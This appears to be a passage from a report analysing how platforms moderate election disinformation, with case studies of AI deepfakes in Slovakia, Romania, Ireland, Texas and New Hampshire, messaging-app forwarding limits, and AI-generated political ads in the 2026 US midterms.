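*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examines how account removals affected a community of right-wing US political accounts that had included the president's, within a larger collection of vaccine content. The odds ratio for content from this community was 0.14, so the odds were 86% lower than earlier data predicted. They were only 64% lower during a later period when Twitter suspended accounts after five violations. The researchers warn that looking at one community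 in isolation can make the policy look more successful than it was. They also cite earlier work that found less misinformation on Twitter overall after the removals.

Research on suspensions in general is divided. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes studies in which suspended users moved to less regulated platforms and saw more radical content there. Misinformation may therefore fall less on other services than on the one that suspended them. Twitter's policies have also changed since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and restored many suspended accounts, including Donald Trump's.

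### The interventions compared

The effects below come from different years and measure different things, so they can't rank the interventions precisely.

| Intervention | Proof needed | Speed | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | None about the post | Immediate | About 6% less resharing of misinformation | Interrupts everyone for a small effect |
| Pausing recommendation | Fast spread and plausible harm | Minutes | Mostly simulated; removing all reshares cut untrustworthy news and news knowledge in 2020 | Delays true breaking news |
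| Emergency ranking changes | A crisis, and ratings of sources | Fast if prepared | Untrustworthy share of news views down about 24%, 2020–21 | Affects all posts from low-rated sources |
| Demotion | Suspicion of the post, or past findings about its source | Immediate for known sources | Feed exposure to repeat offenders down about 70% in 2020; no measurable change in beliefs | Hides some true posts |
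| AI label | Proof of AI origin | At upload if provenance data survive | Belief down 0.14–0.27 SD in two studies; effect on sharing small or uncertain | Doubt about true posts, more trust in unlabelled ones |
| Community note | Evidence that the post misleads, and agreement among raters | 26 hours on average | In 2023, reposts down 46.1% afterwards and 11.6% over a lifetime; views down 13.5% and 5.5% | Late, and most posts never get one |
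| Removal | A breach of the rules | After review | Ends that copy's views; at most 41% of lifetime views if done when notes appeared in 2023 | Silences legitimate speech when wrong |
| Account suspension | Repeated violations or a false identity | Slow to justify, but stops future posts | Odds of content from one targeted community down 86% in 2021 | Silences lawful posts too, and users may move elsewhere |

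## Election fakes on public feeds: Slovakia, Romania, Ireland and Texas

Averages over thousands of posts can't show the effect of one damaging post just before a vote. In Slovakia in 2023, Ireland in 2025 and Texas in 2026, somebody published a fabricated recording or video about a candidate in the last two weeks of a campaign. In Romania in 2024, most of the videos at issue were genuine, but their popularity was allegedly faked.

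### Slovakia, 2023: a recording in the pre-election silence

Slovakia elected its parliament on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, an audio recording appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. The supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and the newspaper quickly called the recording a fake, and fact-checkers at AFP found signs that it was made with AI.

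The recording appeared during a 48-hour silence before the vote, when Slovak politicians and media are supposed to stop campaigning, which restricted the people best placed to refute it. Meta's rule on manipulated media didn't apply because it then covered only video. Fact-checkers could still rate individual posts, but copies also spread through messaging apps, where outsiders can't count them. There is no reliable count of how many people heard the recording or how many of them also saw a correction.

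A denial can't settle whether such a recording is genuine, because a guilty politician would deny it too. A platform could have stopped recommending the recording while forensic experts examined it. Such a pause is easy to reverse in the middle of a campaign, but two days before a vote it can easily last until the polls close. If the recording had been real, voters would then have learned about it too late.

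In another faked recording from the same campaign, Šimečka seemed to propose raising the price of beer. Anyone who listened to both recordings would know to examine this one second, but a detector would treat them alike.

Robert Fico's Smer party won with about 23% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18%. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, so its defeat looked like a sudden reversal. But the recording can hardly explain the gap between those polls and the count, because the people polled had already voted.

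Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed the popular account in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, published in 2024 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They pointed to Slovaks' low trust in institutions, an audience already receptive to pro-Russian stories, and politicians who spread false claims themselves. Their argument suggests that the recording is unlikely to have been decisive, but it can't rule out that the recording changed some votes.

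Smer's lead of nearly 150,000 votes also counts against the recording having decided the election. To cost Progressive Slovakia first place in the two days it circulated, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters directly from that party to Smer, or keep at home more than a fifth of the people who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia.

An effect too small to change which party came first could still have affected who governed. The Slovak National Party, which Fico needed for his majority, cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by only about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the recording helped the party.

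### Romania, 2024: genuine videos and suspicious popularity

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him in single figures. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared no campaign spending.

On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about how the videos had spread. According to these documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, some of them years old and almost unused until then, and one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round on 6 December, two days before the run-off, after Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off.

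Many of the videos showed Georgescu himself speaking or exercising, so they would have passed an authenticity check. The court's ruling mentioned the use of AI in the campaign, but the case was based mainly on hidden promotion and undeclared money.

A system that ranked posts by spread would have found these videos easily. Reviewers still would not have known what to do about them, because they can't tell from a view count whether a politician has become popular or supporters have bought views. The useful evidence was in the accounts, such as when they were created, when they became active and whether they acted together. TikTok had that evidence, but the Romanian election authority mostly did not. TikTok denied favouring Georgescu. On 17 December, the European Commission opened formal proceedings into how the company had managed the risks from its recommendation system and from coordinated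 manipulation.

The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that Romania's tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. There was therefore no single clear answer to who had paid for the popularity, or for whose benefit.

The annulment cancelled more than nine million votes, a far more drastic step than any a platform could take. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence. The Commission also acknowledged that it is hard to prove an online campaign affected a result.

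### Ireland, 2025: a false bulletin that took no forensics to refute

Irish voters were due to elect a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Early that week, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video imitating a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. A synthetic version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. A synthetic correspondent then said that Friday's election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

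The Irish Times reported that the video was live for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. But *Irish Independent* headlines listed in the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* put the videos at 160,000 views, and The Irish Post's *Catherine Connolly targeted with fake AI video announcing end to campaign* gives nearly 200,000.

These figures are compatible if the smaller one covers a single video and the larger ones cover several. According to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, the same operation had published a bulletin claiming that 56% of ballots were spoilt, and another in which the chair of the National Women's Council seemed to say that Connolly belonged in a nursing home. The larger totals may also include extra copies of the withdrawal video, and nobody has published a breakdown. So the figures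 don't show that 160,000 people heard the election was cancelled. The number could be nearer 30,000, or lower if some people watched more than once.

The withdrawal video averaged about 2,500 views an hour, which would not stand out on Facebook. A single share to a large group can bring in many viewers, but the video had only one share for every 150 views, so most of its audience probably came through the account's followers or Facebook's recommendations. If so, a prompt before sharing would have done little to slow it, and pausing recommendations would have done much more.

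The likely harm was serious because anyone who believed the video had a reason not to vote. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, called the clip "highly convincing" and said it took close attention to recognise it as AI-generated. But it was unusually easy to refute without studying the picture. RTÉ could have confirmed within minutes that its newsreader had never read the story, and the Electoral Commission could have confirmed that the vote was going ahead.

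According to The Irish Times, Meta cited impersonation when it removed the account, after the *Irish Independent* had contacted the company. YouTube also shut down a channel with the same videos for impersonation. The Irish Times dates Meta's action to Wednesday 22 October and RTÉ to the day before, though both could be roughly right if it happened around midnight.

There were earlier chances to catch the operation. O'Connor said the group had been producing AI videos for weeks, and an account on X with similar videos seemed to have disappeared in September. Some of the YouTube videos had been up for more than a month, and The Irish Post reports that earlier fakes on the Facebook account stayed online for days. The YouTube videos had only hundreds of views, so a queue ordered by views would have missed them. But checking an account that used a broadcaster's name and branding could have stopped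 the withdrawal video before it was posted.

With the 105-minute half-life for Facebook posts used earlier, less than 1% of a post's views are still to come after 12 hours, so removing it then would prevent few views. The withdrawal video may have been an exception, since press coverage could have sent new viewers to it. Removing the account probably did more good by deleting the older videos and preventing new ones in the final two days than by taking down the withdrawal video, but no one has measured either effect.

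O'Connor noted that YouTube had labeled the videos as synthetic and Facebook had not. The videos got few views on YouTube, but that may be because the channel had few followers, and nobody knows whether the label made any difference.

The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted the platform about its response and reminded it of its duties to protect elections under the EU's Digital Services Act. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission, which contacted Facebook and advised voters to check who was telling them something and why. These emergency responses did not include an estimate of how many voters believed the bulletin or an explanation of why an account with that name had stayed up until a newspaper asked about it.

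### Texas, 2026: a stolen identity and a recycled accusation

Early voting in Texas opened on 19 October 2026. The next day, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos in which a man said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher at a school in San Antonio. Talarico did teach there from 2011 to 2013, and a real Zyon Lewis had been his pupil. But Lewis told a Lead Stories fact-checker by phone on 21 October that he was not the man in the videos, that Talarico had never behaved badly towards him, and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook account (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

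Lead Stories also ran the videos through a detector made by the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The detector was right, but the accusation could still have been true, because a real victim who was afraid to show his face might have used an AI-generated one. Lead Stories needed the phone call to find out whether Lewis had made the accusation and whether it was true.

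This makes Texas a harder case than Ireland. Wrongly slowing a post that says an election is off does little harm, because the election office can correct the record at once, but suppressing an accusation of child abuse may silence a victim. The evidence available in the first hours, a new account and a grave allegation two weeks before a vote, could justify pausing recommendation of the post while someone phoned Lewis, but not deleting it.

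YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, said on 21 October that the videos were very likely deepfakes. Graphika attributed them with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda operation. Researchers at Clemson University and ISD also attributed the videos to Storm-1516.

Much of the evidence came from the operation's past behavior. *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reposts PolitiFact's fact-check of 22 October, which quotes Darren Linvill, who leads Clemson's Media Forensic Hub. He said that Storm-1516 made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate and, like Talarico, a former teacher. PolitiFact also cites a NewsGuard report that the X account was created in September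 and had signed up from Romania.

Linvill said the group used a paid actor for the attack on Walz. Other Russian videos from that campaign also looked like ordinary footage. In one, which PolitiFact debunked, someone in Pennsylvania seemed to tear up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. A detector of AI-generated media isn't designed to catch a real actor reading a false script. The accusations against Walz and Talarico could do the same kind of harm, and a reviewer who remembered the first could have recognised the second without software.

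#### How far the videos travelled

Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, a newsletter article that draws on Linvill's work, reports that about 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation first. Larger political accounts then shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Sellers puts the total at more than 500,000 views by 21 October. YAC News reports more than 850,000 within 24 hours, a figure the security company Alethea gave the *New York Times*. Koithan (2026), in *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*, cites the same newspaper for close to a million views by 22 October. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, puts the count at more than 1.3 million by election day.

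The counts may not cover the same posts, but the pattern they suggest is plausible. If they are comparable, about 65% of the views came in the first 24 hours and 35% afterwards. On that basis, the claim drew views for far longer than the median tweet does, because new accounts kept reposting it.

X suspended the original account, probably about a day or more after the videos appeared. Lead Stories archived the account's post on 21 October, around midday in Texas, and PolitiFact reported the suspension on 22 October. By then other accounts had shared the claim, and the suspension did not affect their posts. Grouping the reposts by fingerprint and limiting them together would have affected more of the remaining audience. The suspension may have reduced the total audience, but there is no evidence that it did.

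Public rebuttals came within two days, but mostly from outside government. On 21 October, after a classified briefing, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes said that Russia was targeting Democrats, and Warner named Talarico. Shalev found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the cybersecurity agency CISA by the eve of the vote. In 2024, those three agencies had publicly blamed Russia for the Pennsylvania ballot video a day after it spread. *Russian Group Was Behind AI-Generated Video of Man Falsely Accusing James Talarico* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official who told the *New York Times* that intelligence assessments did not specify that Russia was trying to harm one party more than the other.

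On X, Talarico faced a false rumour as well as Storm-1516. Political Wire's *Republicans Promoted a False Rumor About Talarico* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on a post claiming that he had been at a mental health facility in Ohio. He had made no campaign appearances for more than a week because of what he and his aides described as a bad case of flu. Allies of his opponent, Ken Paxton, promoted the rumour. By Sunday 11 October the post had millions of views, and that night the facility announced that it had never treated him.

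The rumour reached at least as many people as the deepfake and probably more, and it didn't need a faked picture or voice. A team that looked for synthetic media first would have concentrated on the deepfake, which probably reached fewer people. In both cases, the correction came from someone with direct knowledge, Lewis or the facility, and a platform or fact-checker could have asked them on the first day.

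Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The videos may still have lost him votes, or won him some from people angry about the smear.

### What the tallies of election deepfakes count

Several organisations have tried to count election fakes since 2024, and their totals differ mainly because they count different things.

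In a December 2024 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. The cases came from a list by the magazine *WIRED* that included any known use of AI to make political content. Half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate or deliver their own messages. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what the deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, and concluded that most would still have been cheap.

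The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted only confirmed AI fakes that had gone viral. It found 16 around the 2024 British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, reported that generative AI played a part in about 6% of some 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

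| Tally | What gets in | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Any known political use of AI in 2024 elections | 78 cases, half without deceptive intent |
| Alan Turing Institute | Confirmed AI fakes that went viral in Britain, France and the EU | 27 cases |
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the 2024 US election | About 6% involved generative AI |
| Meta | Posts its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024 | Less than 1% was AI content |

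The two shares depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and fact-checkers can't check everything in their queues. If AI videos take them longer to check than written claims, AI content will be underrepresented among the posts they rate. A tally like Meta's would not have included the Haifa video described earlier, since no fact-checker rated it. The Turing count leaves out small fakes that may have ruined a local campaign, and all four leave out fakes that nobody recognised.

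The totals are also old. AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024, according to PolitiFact's Loreben Tuquero (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026), and cheap, convincing video became common only afterwards. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads in the midterms, worth more than $137 million, in paid advertising alone. According to Xinhua, it called this "almost certainly" an undercount.

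Borderline cases make comparisons between years even harder. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video in which Talarico appeared to read out his own old tweets. Whether a fabricated performance of someone's real words counts as a deepfake, as deception or as neither depends on the counting rule, and one prolific campaign committee could double a total that includes such videos. NPR's photo caption in Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, which refers to the number of fakes and leaves open how much harm they did.

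A count of incidents is a poor measure of harm because it would give the Slovak recording about buying votes the same weight as the one about the price of beer. A more useful tally would record each fake's claim, its views before and after any action, the time left before the vote, and what would have happened to a voter who believed the claim.

Tallies also can't show whether moderation works. A fake that a platform catches after 200 views seldom makes the news and may never enter a database. Well-known cases are mostly ones where the response was slow, as in Ireland, so they make platforms look slow. They may also understate the harm, because people only know about fakes that somebody exposed.

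### Why neither "it worked" nor "no effect" is easy to show

To know what a fake did to an election, a researcher would have to compare the result with that of the same election without the fake, which nobody can observe. The community-notes study described earlier could build a comparison for each noted post because thousands of similar posts never got a note, but there was only one Texas Senate race in 2026 to study.

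Romania's repeat election in May 2025 doesn't show what would have happened in December 2024 if Georgescu's videos had spread without help. The centrist Nicușor Dan won the repeat election, but the authorities had barred Georgescu from running, turnout was much higher, and the country had spent months arguing about the annulment.

The usual substitute is to compare polls taken before and after a fake, but polls are too imprecise. If two polls of 1,000 people measure support for a party that has 20%, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take more than 12,000 people per poll. Even then, other news in the same week could have moved voters. The effect of a fake that took one point from a candidate would be almost impossible to detect this way.

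During a government shutdown, Republicans published a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. A week later, an NBC News poll found that 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed Democrats. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* treats this as a sign that seeing the deepfake on X had not changed minds. But the poll shows only where opinion stood. Without the deepfake, the figures might have been the same, or they might have been 54% and 40%.

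The headline of Javaid's report, that AI ads didn't sway voters, has the same problem if it rests on who won. Republican candidates suffered heavy losses, but a losing side may have lost by less because of its ads. Strategists also told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which followed a meeting of researchers and policy experts just before the midterms, still listed AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

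Claims that a fake succeeded are no stronger. In Slovakia, people inferred that the recording had an effect because Šimečka lost after it appeared. In Ireland, one of the fake bulletins announced that 56% of ballots were spoilt, and in the real election about 13% were, a record share. The same reasoning could suggest that the fake contributed to that record, but some critics of the small field of candidates had been openly urging people to spoil their ballots, and the fake may have imitated their campaign instead of adding to it.

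A small audience and a wide winning margin can sometimes rule out a large effect without a comparison. Connolly won about 63% of first-preference votes and finished roughly 490,000 votes ahead of Humphreys. Even if each of the 200,000 views in the highest estimate had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, she would still have won easily. This is true regardless of how many viewers believed the fakes. The calculation applies only to who won, and doesn't rule out that the fakes caused a few hundred people to miss their chance to vote.

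The same calculation can't be done for Slovakia because the audience is unknown. For Texas, it would require knowing how many of the 1.3 million views came from Texans, which only X could estimate. Comparing votes cast before and after 20 October wouldn't help much either, because people who vote early differ from those who wait, and the ballot is secret.

Platforms could collect better evidence than past elections provide. X, for example, could have randomly chosen half of the accounts that reposted the Talarico videos and stopped recommending their posts for a few hours while fact-checkers phoned Lewis. Comparing the two halves would have shown how many views the pause prevented, though posts in one half could still have influenced the other. A follow-up survey of people who saw the videos and similar people who did not could then have compared their beliefs. Neither step would have shown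 how many votes changed.

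## Election fakes by phone, private message and paid advertisement

The fakes in Ireland and Texas had public view counts, however rough. A phone call has none, and neither does an encrypted message, because the company that carries it can't read it. An advertisement has an audience figure, but the advertiser bought that audience, so a fast rise in views mostly reflects spending. A moderator who ranked items by how fast they spread would miss the calls and messages and misread the advertisements.

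### New Hampshire, 2024: a cloned voice on the phone

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, people in the state answered calls from a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. It told them that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump and that they should save their vote for November. People who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election. The caller ID displayed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. She was helping to organise write-in votes for Biden, who was not on the ballot.

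John Formella, the state's attorney general, estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Investigators had to work backwards through phone company records. A call often passes through several companies, and each records which one handed it over. An industry group that traces illegal calls followed the records to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, and to its customer Life Corporation, a Texas company. Formella named both on 6 February.

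On 23 February, the public learned who had commissioned the calls when a New Orleans magician told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted it and said he had wanted to expose the dangers of AI. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls.

The security company Pindrop analysed the recording and correctly concluded that ElevenLabs software had produced the voice, but by then the primary was over. Nobody can label or demote a call after someone has heard it. A detector could have stopped the calls only by monitoring everyone's calls as they connected. The claim was easy to refute, and Formella's office told voters to ignore the message the day after the calls.

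The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using a false caller ID. Lingo had agreed a month earlier to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was not a real election because the Democratic National Committee had refused to recognise it.

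The main safeguards against a repeat are checks on the caller's identity and liability for the phone company. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts signs the caller ID with one of three grades. The highest grade means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls the highest grade without checking, which made them look more trustworthy. Since the settlement, a company that signs carelessly risks a large penalty. Identity checks would catch a human impersonator as well as a cloned voice.

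Nobody has measured how many similar calls these measures prevented. Fines on individuals may not deter much. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected less than $7,000 of more than $200 million in robocall fines. A phone company that wants to stay in business is probably easier to deter. The FCC also ruled in February 2024 that the 1991 law on automated calls covers AI voices, though the law already covered recorded messages.

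A phone company's nearest substitute for velocity is a burst of short calls that all display one number, especially a private mobile number that has never made mass calls. An election office can't see the burst and has to rely on complaints. If one recipient in 500 complained, 10,000 calls would produce 20 complaints, enough to justify a public warning about a false claim on voting. Neither signal would catch a fraudster who clones a relative's voice and calls one family.

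The calls did not change who won. Biden beat Phillips by about 55,000 votes, more than twice the highest estimate of the number of calls.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It can still limit forwarding, because each message carries a count of how many times it has been forwarded, and the app on each phone can apply a rule to that count.

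After rumours about child kidnappers led to lynchings in India in 2018, WhatsApp limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and users elsewhere to 20. It extended the five-chat limit to all countries in January 2019. In April 2020, it reduced the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been through a chain of five or more forwards.

A chat can be a group, and groups then had up to 256 members. A single forward could reach up to 5,120 people under the limit of 20 chats, 1,280 under the limit of five and 256 under the limit of one. Users can forward the message again to other chats, so the limits make it harder to spread but don't cap its audience.

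WhatsApp said the 2019 limit reduced forwarding by 25% and the 2020 limit reduced highly forwarded messages by 70%. The company did not publish the data behind these figures, which cover true messages as well as false ones. Users can also save a video and send it as a new message, which resets the forwarding count. Exposure to fakes may therefore have fallen by much less than 70%.

Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues modelled the five-chat limit in 2019, using messages from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia that anyone with an invitation link could join. They found that the limit could delay a message considerably but could not stop a highly viral one from spreading through such groups. Their study came before the stricter limit of 2020.

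Delaying a false message before an election can be as good as stopping it. If 100 people have the message 48 hours before the polls close, and its audience doubles every three hours without a forwarding limit and every nine hours with one, it would reach 6.5 million people by the close of voting without the limit and about 4,000 with it. But if the vote were three weeks away, the slower message would reach 6.5 million people after six days, and the limit would have prevented little unless fact-checkers used the extra time. Real messages spread more slowly as people tire of them, so both figures are too high, but the benefit of a delay still depends on how close the vote is.

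### Brazil, 2018: what moved through the groups

Brazil's 2018 presidential election is the best-known case in which false pictures spread largely through messaging groups. Cristina Tardáguila, Fabrício Benevenuto and Pablo Ortellado collected more than 100,000 political images from 347 public WhatsApp groups and had the fact-checking agency Lupa examine the 50 most shared. Only four were fully true, while eight were completely false, 16 were real pictures used out of context or with distorted data, and four made claims with no reliable source.

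A perfect detector of altered images would not have flagged most of the misleading ones. The researchers couldn't see messages in family groups or other private chats, so the 50 images may not have been the most shared on all of WhatsApp.

The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported during the campaign that businesses had bought bulk messaging against the Workers' Party. A WhatsApp official acknowledged in 2019 that companies had sent bulk messages during the election, against the platform's rules.

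WhatsApp can detect bulk sending without reading messages, because a new account that messages hundreds of strangers in its first hour doesn't behave like an ordinary user. In 2019 the company said it banned about two million accounts a month for such behaviour, more than three quarters of them without a recent report from a user. This kind of detection works against paid campaigns, but not against a rumour that ordinary people pass on to their relatives.

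### How tip lines estimate spread

A tip line is a phone number where people can forward suspicious messages to fact-checkers. Software groups near-identical items and sends back an existing fact-check if there is one. Each forwarded copy also gives fact-checkers a little information about how widely the message is circulating.

If a share s of the people who see a message send it to a tip line, its audience is roughly the number of tips divided by s, but nobody knows s. Thirty tips would imply an audience of 300,000 if one viewer in 10,000 reports the message, and 30,000 if one in 1,000 does. The change in tips is more useful. If a message produces five, ten and then 20 tips in successive hours, its audience is probably doubling every hour, whatever s is, as long as s stays the same. But a television report about the tip line could raise s and double the tips overnight.

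WhatsApp also provides a rough measure of spread. Its software for businesses, which many tip lines use, marks messages that have been forwarded more than five times. A fact-checker who has received only one tip about each of two new claims could start with the claim in the marked message.

Ashkan Kazemi and colleagues compared tips sent to a tip line during India's 2019 general election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tip line covered the most popular content well, and most of that content reached it before appearing in the groups. Tips are therefore a reasonable early warning, at least for messages that also reach public groups. However, a fake that nobody doubts produces no tips, just as it gets no community note on X.

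Tip lines are better at finding fakes than at limiting their spread. Fact-checkers can reply to the person who asked, but they can't find the other recipients, so they can only publish the correction and hope people forward it.

### Paid advertisements in the 2026 midterms

According to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, American campaigns spent that amount on promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the ads. The spending was still less than 2% of the total for campaign advertising, which the tracking firm AdImpact put at more than $10 billion.

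The most detailed public count of AI political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and look for AI visuals and deepfakes in the television, streaming and online ads they already monitor. They confirm the suspected cases and take the spending estimates from AdImpact. The first row of the table below comes from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

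| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | From Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% | 70% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The percentages imply that about 16 ads had a disclaimer in May, 51 in September and 59 in October. If the project removed no ads from its list, only about 15% of those it added between September and October disclosed their use of AI. The true rate of disclosure was probably lower still, because labelled ads can be found by searching for disclaimers and are therefore easier to find than unlabelled ads that look like ordinary footage.

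The count is also a poor measure of deception. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the uses range from a generic handshake, in place of stock footage, to a candidate's likeness. Even an ad whose only AI-made element is a handshake adds its whole budget to the total.

Even the disclosed ads may have informed few viewers. In an ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, a synthetic James Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and ends up drawing in the Bible with crayons. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that the AI notice appears at the 20-second mark, so anyone who skipped the ad earlier didn't see it. Dale Leal says the ad used remarks Talarico really had made, whereas Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, and an AI label doesn't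 settle which description is fairer.

Campaigns have a reason to leave the label off when the law lets them, because many voters distrust AI content. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) cites a Marist University survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a separate survey in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they had never said.

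No federal law requires a disclaimer on political ads made with AI. PolitiFact counted 16 states with laws on AI in campaigns before the 2024 election, and the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 by June 2026. Most require a label, but some apply only close to the vote. The Texas ban on deepfakes covers only the last 30 days before an election. PolitiFact describes six AI ads mocking Talarico that Citizens for Sanity posted about six months before the vote, outside that period.

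### Did the advertisements sway anyone?

According to the headline of Javaid's NPR report, AI ads didn't sway voters. That claim seems to rest on heavy Republican losses and strategists' impressions, not on comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who didn't. Republican sponsors paid for most of the ads, but they may have used them most in races that were already going badly. AI ads also made up so little of total spending that even effective ones could have gone unnoticed in the results.

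Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ordinary political ads in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, and found that an ad changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. This suggests that AI ads will have small effects too, since they would have to be unusually persuasive to do much better. But cheap ads that work as well as expensive ones still help a campaign, because it can make more of them.

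A report by New York University's Center on Technology Policy finds that current evidence does not establish whether AI-assisted political ads change election outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The report suggests that campaigns may gain more from mobilising supporters and raising money. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that an ad may influence even people who know it is AI-generated. He also worries that voters will conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and disregard accurate information.

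The effects of advertisements are much easier to test than those of ordinary posts. A platform could withhold an ad from a randomly chosen tenth of the people it was due to reach and survey both groups afterwards. The platform would need the advertiser's agreement, or a rule that makes such tests a condition of running political ads.

### Reviewing an ad before it runs

For a paid ad, a platform can estimate spread from the budget instead of from velocity. The expected number of views is the budget divided by the price per thousand views, times 1,000. EconoTimes found a federal filing that lists $80,000 of media spending against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. At $20 per thousand, a price chosen for illustration, that would buy four million views. The platform selling the ad can calculate this before anyone sees it, and a review at that point can prevent all of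 the harm from paid views. A review that takes a day does the public no harm and delays the advertiser only slightly.

Outsiders can learn about a paid ad only after it starts to run. The filing on El-Sayed is dated two days after the advertising first reached the public, and it doesn't identify which ad the money paid for. Platforms' ad libraries show more.

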